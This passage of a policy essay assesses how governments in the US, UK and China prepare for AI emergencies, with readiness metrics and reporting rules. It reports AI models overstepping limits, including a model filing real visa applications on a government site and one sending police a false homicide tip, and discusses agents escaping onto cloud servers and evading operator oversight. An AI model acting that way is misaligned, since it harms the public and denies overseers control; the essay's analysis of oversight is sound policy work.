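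The government has been slow to publish the results of its latest pandemic exercise too. Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 4th November 2025* (2025) reports that Exercise Pegasus involved thousands of people and an imaginary virus, and took place on three days in September and October 2025. The Inquiry had recommended publishing a report within three months of any exercise and an action plan within six. The full Pegasus report was due in winter 2026, more than a year after the exercise's last day in autumn 2025. Some of the wait is explained by a further session on recovery, which officials had planned for the summer. They also used early findings in a UK government strategy published in March.

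### Measures a reader can check

Outsiders could judge an emergency body's readiness better from a few numbers than from a statement that it has held an exercise. The targets below are suggestions that fit the 52-hour time budget.

| Measure | How to test it | Target | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a developer to reach a duty officer who can act | Unannounced calls, mostly at night and weekends | 15 minutes | Almost 36 hours before anyone dealt with OpenAI's email |
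| Time until a government expert can read the logs and run the model | A yearly live drill with each frontier developer | 8 hours | 12 days before Services Australia asked OpenAI for details |
| Time to find and cut off a harmless test program on cloud computers | A live drill with cloud companies | 2 hours | About an hour for the AI Security Institute to stop its own tests, once it had noticed |
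| Share of exercise findings closed within a year | A public count that an auditor checks | 80%, including every serious one | 36% of the Cygnus lessons after more than three and a half years |

Officials could meet some of these targets without becoming better prepared. They might close the easy findings first, or call the duty officer at the same hour every month. An auditor should choose the times of the calls and count a finding as closed only when a later exercise shows the problem is fixed. A body could also improve its score by running exercises too easy to reveal problems, so the auditor should publish the number of findings along with the share closed.

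The body can publish these figures without telling an attacker much. For example, it can report that experts got access to the model in 19 hours, so the public can object to the delay, but keep the cause secret until someone has fixed it.

The Inquiry recommends a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, which is too long a gap for an AI body. If a quarter of its staff leave each year, only 42% of those who took part in one exercise will still be there for the next (0.75³ ≈ 0.42), and AI models will have changed several times. A large exercise every year, with a call-out every week, would suit it better. The exercises can use real near misses as scenarios. The British government is looking at how to identify and report them, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

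### What happened after the vaccine successes

The UK Vaccine Taskforce closed in October 2022. According to the UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce*, buying vaccines became a permanent job of the UK Health Security Agency, while the Office for Life Sciences took over bringing vaccine manufacturing to Britain. Announcing the move that June, the health secretary promised to preserve the taskforce's "innovative approaches, skills and operating model", according to Markson (2022), *Vaccine Taskforce to become part of UK Health Security Agency*.

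Staff moved to the new agency, but they seem to have lost their quick route to decisions, judging by the six-month delay to Moderna's deal that Hockley described. In 2022, the company that owned the unfinished national vaccine manufacturing centre, built largely with public money, sold it to the American manufacturer Catalent. A government could reasonably decide that it no longer needed its own factory once Moderna had agreed to build one. The lapse of the taskforce's register of trial volunteers is harder to explain, because keeping a list costs little and rebuilding one during an epidemic takes time.

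Operation Warp Speed ended by agreement between the two departments that ran it, and HHS took sole charge on 1 January 2022, during the Omicron wave. GAO's *COVID-19* (2022) warned that month that HHS had worked out what staff it needed but had no strategy for replacing the defence department's specialists. HHS rejected the recommendation to write one, and its new unit worked without a hiring plan for 17 months, until June 2023. By November 2024 HHS had made the unit's temporary and borrowed posts permanent, and GAO then closed the recommendation.

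GAO also found that the departments planned to ask their own staff, but not the vaccine companies, what lessons they had learned. HHS later consulted the companies. An AI body should also consult developers and cloud companies before it closes, while the people who handled the crisis still remember what went wrong.

### Whether to set an end date

A fixed end date makes it harder for a government to turn emergency privileges into routine ones. Without one, a body that may buy without competition has a strong incentive to keep finding emergencies. An end date also helps with recruitment, as it did with Catherine Bingham, and it forces ministers to explain why the body should continue instead of letting it continue by default.

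The drawback is that people start looking for other jobs before the date arrives, and the best people may find them first. The date may also fall in the middle of a crisis. Legislators can also let a useful body lapse by accident. In July 2023 an American programme that checked security at about 3,200 high-risk chemical sites lost its legal authority after one senator blocked a quick vote to extend it, although the House of Representatives had approved the extension almost unanimously.

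Unlike a pandemic, the risk from AI will probably last as long as developers keep improving their models, so closing the whole body would be a poor choice. The law could instead set an end date for the body's privileges and its leader's term, and keep the staff and records. Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce kept its researchers by becoming a permanent institute within months.

Suppose the law creates an AI taskforce for two years and names from the start the agency that will inherit its work. After 18 months, an outside reviewer reports to the legislature, and the taskforce and the agency begin to run the duty desk together. At the end of the second year, the taskforce's legal powers, exemption from purchasing rules and emergency spending limit expire unless the legislature votes to renew them. The chair leaves, and about a dozen specialists, enough to keep two on duty at all times, move to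 the agency on permanent contracts. Borrowed staff return to their old jobs but stay on the reserve list, and the agency names one person to look after the decision logs, model access agreements and draft orders.

The permanent specialists could still grow too close to the companies, so the limits on hiring from any one developer should continue. The government should also confirm that the handover has worked before it closes the taskforce. An auditor could make the same unannounced calls to both organisations and let the taskforce close only when the new team had matched its response times for three months. A year later, the government could call back the reservists without warning and check how many arrived and whether they could still open the files.

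## How the bodies and proposals of 2026 measure up

Few of the bodies governments announced in 2026 are developed enough to need a handover plan. Most coordinate policy by bringing departments together, commissioning studies and negotiating with companies. An emergency body must also be able to act immediately if a developer reports that an agent has copied itself onto rented servers.

The table applies seven questions from the earlier sections to four sets of arrangements as they stood on 5 December 2026. The British column combines several bodies because none does the whole job alone.

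| Question | US: Super Intelligence Force | US: FRONTIER Act (a bill) | UK: taskforce, institute and cyber agency | China: emergency plans and reporting rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will it hear in time? | Officials demand immediate reports and plan a reporting system | Evaluators would have up to 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophe | A 24-hour rule is before Parliament, but not for frontier developers as such | Network operators must report serious cyber incidents within hours |
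| Who commands? | A chair for policy, but no known incident commander | Secretary of Commerce | The cyber agency or ministers for cyberattacks; undecided for AI agents | Party and government leaders, depending on severity |
| What may it order? | Nothing that officials have made public | Suspension or restriction of a model | Almost anything, through emergency regulations that nobody has used | Suspension of AI services and limits on networks |
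| Who staffs it? | Senior officials with other jobs | A new office, not yet in existence | More than 100 technical staff at the institute, plus the cyber agency | Government agencies and companies' own teams |
| What guards against capture? | A voluntary accord with the companies | Reports to Congress | Parliament and civil service rules, but one office also promotes AI | Very little outside scrutiny |
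| What guards against error? | No known independent reviewer | An expedited hearing, with no stated deadline | Courts and Parliament, mostly afterwards | Weak independent review |
| Has it rehearsed? | No known exercise | No | Large exercises for other emergencies | Rules require exercises, but outsiders cannot judge the results |

### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). He had earlier ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. A month after the announcement, the Justice Department launched its own, similarly named task force to stop "bad actors at home or abroad" from manipulating the technology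 (Bonk, 2026, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*).

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force. Its other leaders are Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon; Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025; and Scott Kupor, whom Trump chose that year to run the federal personnel office. The group could therefore draw on intelligence, military technology, consumer protection law and hiring, though all four already had demanding jobs.

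The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle advanced AI (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). That period ends on about 12 February 2027. The Force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of AI models. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, took charge of following up on an accord with AI companies, and Michael took charge of building a system for reporting incidents.

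This is a sensible agenda for a policy group. Michael's system could fix the stage that wastes the most time after a company finds a problem. But a 120-day review cannot help a developer that needs to reach someone this weekend. The published agenda also includes no duty desk, reserve or incident commander.

### An accord that Trump called "morally binding"

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord of 29 September, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies also endorsed precautions against cyber, biological and chemical threats and against unintended actions by AI models. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

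The administration chose this approach because it would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, a preference the vice president praised on the day of the signing, Robles reported. An accord also takes much less time than a law. The government can change it as the technology changes, and companies may share more with officials who aren't going to fine them. If the reports are right, the pause in cryptography research shows that a request can work when the companies already agree with its purpose.

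Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms more critically: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The vaccine programmes also relied on cooperation, but they paid companies to do something they wanted to do. The accord calls for companies to spend money on controls and expose their own mistakes, with no payment for doing so and no penalty for refusing. A company in financial trouble could drop its commitments when they were most needed.

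Another weakness is that the six signatories do not include Amazon and Microsoft, which run two of the largest cloud services. If a model escaped to rented computers, these companies' night staff might be more useful than the developer's. Clayton told a meeting in November that more companies could join.

In June, before the administration created the Force, the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that contradictory views on regulation, susceptibility to outside interests and gutted agencies had undermined trust in the government's ability to oversee AI. The cyber agency CISA, for example, lost about a third of its staff, and the Force has not replaced them.

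### What American officials now count as an incident

The Force's first case began when Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of an American government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way, in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic reported the episode itself, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

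The Force's leaders responded by demanding that developers disclose incidents immediately. They warned that delayed notification "will not be tolerated", but did not specify a penalty.

NIST, NSA and CISA published more practical advice on 16 October, the day after the Force's first meeting. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents, covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Under these practices, a company should monitor its agents, check that the monitors work, preserve evidence and strengthen containment before it restarts an agent. It should also notify the government and anyone affected.

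The three agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take, and those actions compromise the limits or oversight its operator imposed. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. This definition is much broader than New York's and would probably have covered both the visa applications and the Medicare breach. The agencies also ask companies to share near misses.

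However, the definition excludes actions that an attacker directed, for example by hiding instructions in a web page the agent reads. This exclusion helps researchers measure how often agents cross boundaries by themselves, but a company calling in an emergency may not know whether anyone manipulated the agent. The reporting system should accept the call first and let analysts classify the incident later.

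The biggest problem in another of Anthropic's cases was slow detection, which immediate reporting would not have solved. In July one of its models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, nearly all of which came before the company knew. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to eight weeks to notice the intrusion. The illustrative time budget given earlier allowed six hours for detection, which looks optimistic for incidents that do no obvious damage. The practices on monitoring may therefore save more time than any reporting deadline, but they are voluntary.

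Choosing Michael to build the reporting system also creates a conflict. He works for the Pentagon, which designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and under the Force's plan Anthropic would report its worst failures through his system. Michael may design a fair system, but a company's lawyers would have good reason to hesitate to use it. Companies would have less to fear if a civilian agency received the reports and the law barred contract negotiators from seeing them.

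### Easing liability for companies that report

According to *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026), the Force's officials changed their approach at a private White House meeting on 12 November and advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, possibly longer. An unnamed administration official said the old standards for taking action against companies might discourage them from sharing important information.

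The concern is reasonable, because a candid report may explain what engineers knew, when they knew it and which safeguards failed. Hoefer points out that all of this would be valuable to a regulator, a prosecutor or someone suing the company.

A calculation shows the promise and the danger of easing liability. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a company $20 million in penalties and other consequences. If the company stays quiet, officials have a 30% chance of finding out, and they would then impose $50 million in penalties. Concealment therefore costs $15 million on average, so a company that cares only about money will keep quiet.

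| Rule | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of concealment | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original penalties | $20 million | $15 million | Conceal |
| Half penalties for everyone | $10 million | $7.5 million | Conceal |
| Half penalties only for companies that report promptly | $10 million | $15 million | Report |

The figures are invented. In this example, halving the penalties for everyone changes nothing, because it also lowers the penalties for concealment. The relief has to depend on prompt reporting. October's threats and November's concessions could therefore work together if agencies reserved the threats for companies that hid incidents.

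American aviation has a scheme of this kind. Since the 1970s, pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty if the pilot reported within ten days and the mistake was inadvertent, but not for crimes or accidents. Ten days would be too long for an AI incident, but the other conditions would transfer well, including sending reports to an agency that does not punish anyone.

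The November advice is weaker than that scheme in two ways. First, advice given at a closed meeting gives a company little to rely on in a dispute, so agencies would need to publish what they will and will not overlook. Second, federal agencies can limit only their own actions, so they cannot stop a state regulator or a private lawsuit, and a company planning a stock market listing may fear the effect on investors more than any fine.

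### Which Americans could respond tonight

The people who could help immediately in an AI crisis work for existing agencies, mainly CISA, the FBI, the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre. Some departments also look after their own industries. The Treasury, for instance, has an office that coordinates the response to cyber incidents at banks and other financial companies, as Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* explains.

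The Force's most urgent unfinished job is deciding which of them should lead. In May 2026 more than 400 people from government, industry and universities attended a federal workshop on AI incidents. The resulting report, announced in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists as future work a clearer division of responsibilities among developers, the businesses that deploy their models, and users. It also calls for better ways to monitor systems, collect evidence and share information.

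The government has some preparations to build on. An executive order in June directed agencies to develop a voluntary framework for companies to disclose their models, and to widen the routes for hiring cybersecurity specialists. Both tasks were due by 1 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The Force could use the framework to reach the right engineers at each company and draw on the new recruits for a duty rota.

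Congress could create a more permanent body through the FRONTIER Act, which would establish an Office of AI Security alongside the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders. A permanent office could keep records and contacts when the Force's leaders leave. Together with the power to suspend a model, it would come closer to a real emergency body than anything else proposed in Washington.

But a new office would take time to become useful. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027 and the office recruited as quickly as Britain's AI Security Institute did, it would have about two dozen specialists by November. It could also duplicate the work of the existing testing centre, or compete with it for the same few experts. Moving the centre's experts into the new office would avoid both problems, provided the law also assigned responsibility for responding to emergencies during the move. And a statute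 would not protect the office from cuts, as CISA's experience shows.

### The UK Prime Minister's AI Taskforce

The British government explicitly modelled the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce on its Vaccine Taskforce. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), which announced the new body on 24 July, cites the Vaccine Taskforce as proof that an empowered unit with clear accountability to the prime minister can achieve extraordinary results. Patrick Vallance, who pushed for the vaccine body in 2020, chairs the AI Taskforce.

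The AI Taskforce has less in common with the Vaccine Taskforce than the announcement suggests. The Vaccine Taskforce had one measurable goal, while the AI Taskforce is supposed to transform public services, increase growth across the country and direct the government's whole AI strategy. Catherine Bingham chaired the vaccine body for a fixed six months. Vallance was also appointed to chair a programme to develop the area between Oxford and Cambridge.

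The reporting lines are less clear too. Vallance reports directly to the prime minister, but the taskforce reports to both the cabinet secretary, who heads the civil service, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who also leads the taskforce. Three senior people can share the running of a long reform programme, but responders to an incident need to take instructions from one person.

The government has good reasons to put AI policy at the centre of government. Hospitals, schools and the benefits system all use AI, and no single department could tell the others what to do. A prime minister's support can also help a small team get answers quickly. The taskforce's main job is to speed up the adoption of useful tools, and it can do that without ever handling an emergency.

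The same reorganisation moved responsibility for the AI Security Institute from the science department to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, where the taskforce also sits. The institute's warnings now have a shorter route to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. The route appears to work, since in November he asked the institute to publish a letter in which it had briefed him on the growing risks.

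But one office now promotes AI and oversees the people who look for its dangers. The US Atomic Energy Commission similarly promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the two jobs in the 1970s, because many people thought promoting the industry had weakened its regulation. The parallel is imperfect because the British institute has no regulatory powers, but its staff might still find it harder to recommend suspending a model that their own office had just used to build a public service. The government could reduce this risk by letting the institute's head report serious findings directly to Parliament.

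### British plans for incidents involving AI agents

The plans that matter most for an emergency came on 12 October, when Narayan told Parliament that the government would "establish a specialist capability" for major incidents involving AI agents. The National Cyber Security Centre, the AI Security Institute and the department responsible for digital policy are working on it with the Cabinet Office. Their task is to plan how the government would find out what had gone wrong, contain the risk and support the people affected.

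The official reasoning closely matches the argument for a separate emergency body. The Cabinet Office warned that a major incident involving AI agents could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies that governments designed their responses for, and that handling one would require new expertise. Narayan added that the government could not rely only on the companies to assess the risks.

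This is a better starting point than the American one, because the planners include people who can investigate a model and people who respond to cyberattacks at night. But they were still developing the plans when Narayan spoke, and he did not name a leader or a completion date. If a developer called tonight, the cyber centre could start work on a compromised network and ministers could meet in COBR. The institute could offer advice and test the model if the company agreed. But officials would still have to decide who was directing the whole response.

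They should be able to afford to staff a duty desk. Even at the top of the institute's usual pay range, salaries for the 11 people needed to keep two specialists on duty would total about £1.6 million a year. That is about 0.3% of the £500 million that the November Budget provided, on top of an earlier £200 million, for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

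The government has made more progress on prevention. In two pilots, officials used AI to find and address 1,352 weaknesses that an agent or a criminal could have used in the software of 18 government departments and other participants. Narayan announced an urgent extension of the work, but the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions still came about six weeks later.

### The new Cabinet committee and the next plan

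Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI on 30 November, four days after that attack, and will chair it himself. The Prime Minister's Office said the committee would unlock the opportunities of AI and manage the technology safely. Cabinet committees settle disagreements between ministers, and this one could decide within weeks which department should lead the response to an agent incident or whether developers must report one.

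It would be a poor place to run the response itself, because COBR already does that. If the two committees share many ministers, the government should state in advance that COBR takes over during an incident, so that officials do not prepare papers for both.

Burnham also ordered an investigation of the attack, an expert review of its lessons and a rapid check of every department's cyber defences. These may reveal more than a planned exercise would, because the attack tested real systems and staff. The reviews will help other departments only if someone tracks the repairs, which the follow-up to Exercise Cygnus failed to do.

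The government says it will propose an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill committing itself to review whether the new rules should cover government services. As the bill stands, its 24-hour reporting duty might therefore apply to an energy company but not to the department that pays pensions, a surprising gap. The gap made little difference this time, because the department turned to the cyber centre without being required to.

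The government plans to publish its National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December 2026. Ministers have described it as an upgrade to the country's defences and a call for businesses to protect themselves. The plan would be an obvious place to name who would lead the response to an incident involving AI agents, give developers a number to call at night and set a date for the first live drill.

### China's emergency plans

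China has added AI to an emergency system that already covers floods, epidemics and industrial accidents, and has not announced a separate emergency body for it. Its revised national emergency plan, published in February 2025, includes AI security among the risks that officials should prepare for. Two months later President Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's leaders that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies.

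In September 2025 a Chinese national standards committee added guidance for companies that offer generative AI services, such as chatbots. The guidance grades incidents by severity and divides the response into four phases: preparing, monitoring and warning, handling the incident, and reviewing it to improve the next response. Following the guidance is voluntary, but companies have good reason to do so because regulators can order a service to suspend operations for serious breaches of the rules.

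The Chinese system's main strength, on paper, is its speed. Under rules in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report a significant cyber incident within an hour, and most other network operators within four hours. The four-hour deadline matches the faster version of the earlier time budget. The definition of an incident includes harm from faulty software as well as attacks, so it could cover some AI malfunctions.

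A legal deadline does not guarantee that people will report bad news. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an online system that let hospitals report unusual infections directly to national officials. The New York Times later found that Wuhan's hospitals deferred to local officials in December 2019 instead of using the system as intended. National health officials first learned of the new disease from leaked documents. Staff at an AI company might be just as reluctant to embarrass a local government that had invested in it.

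The system also offers few protections against abuse. The central government can approve temporary restrictions on communications in a region to deal with a serious threat to public order. After riots in Xinjiang in July 2009, the authorities cut off most internet access there for about ten months. Ministers in a democracy could misuse such a power too, but courts, journalists and opposition parties could challenge them.

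It is also unclear whether China's arrangements would work against loss of control. The guidance for AI services covers forbidden content, data leaks and technical failures in services offered to users. An agent escaping from a company's internal tests is a different problem. Chinese officials may have unpublished plans for such an escape, but foreign governments would need to know at least whom to call.

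### When one country should warn another

The Medicare breach involved more than one country from the start, but OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for public tip-offs. An international procedure would need a rule for deciding which incidents to report, and someone in each country to receive the reports.

The eight criteria proposed on LessWrong are one attempt at such a rule. Countries already use a simpler one under the World Health Organization's rules for epidemics. A country must notify the organisation if its officials judge that an event meets at least two of four criteria: it has a serious effect on public health, it is unusual, it could spread to other countries, and it might lead to restrictions on travel or trade.

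Adapted to AI, this test would have caught the Medicare breach, because the event was unusual and had already crossed a border, even though the harm was small. It would also have caught an escaped model before anyone was hurt. The test might be too sensitive, though, because almost any new kind of AI failure is unusual and most models serve customers abroad. Officials could limit false alarms by treating a first notice as a private warning between duty desks and requiring stronger evidence for a public warning.

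The health rules would be too slow for an AI incident. They give a country 48 hours to assess a report and another 24 to notify, which together exceed the 52-hour budget. A telephone call should come first and the formal assessment afterwards.

Fear of the consequences delays reporting by countries as well as companies. After South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021, many governments banned flights from southern Africa. If a country reported an escaped model, others might similarly block its AI companies. Governments could agree that any restrictions must target the model involved and end when the danger has passed.

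Burnham hopes to win support for some of this when Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He wants a "Manchester Compact" on AI with four principles: people should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check developers' work; and AI should serve the public good. He has also offered other countries the AI Security Institute's expertise, and the institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami.

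The group includes both the United States and China, which makes it a better forum for dealing with loss of control than a group of allies would be, but also makes agreement harder. The American government prefers voluntary arrangements with its own companies, and neither country will want to reveal a weakness that the other could exploit. A compact that stated the principles but left out deadlines and contact details would do little to help the responders on duty.

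Governments could set up the contacts without waiting for a compact. Each member of the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, already keeps a contact point available at all hours to help other members preserve electronic evidence. The United States, Britain and Australia are members. Members could train the staff at their contact points to recognise an AI incident and give them a direct line to the national AI testing body. China is outside the treaty, so it would need a separate channel.
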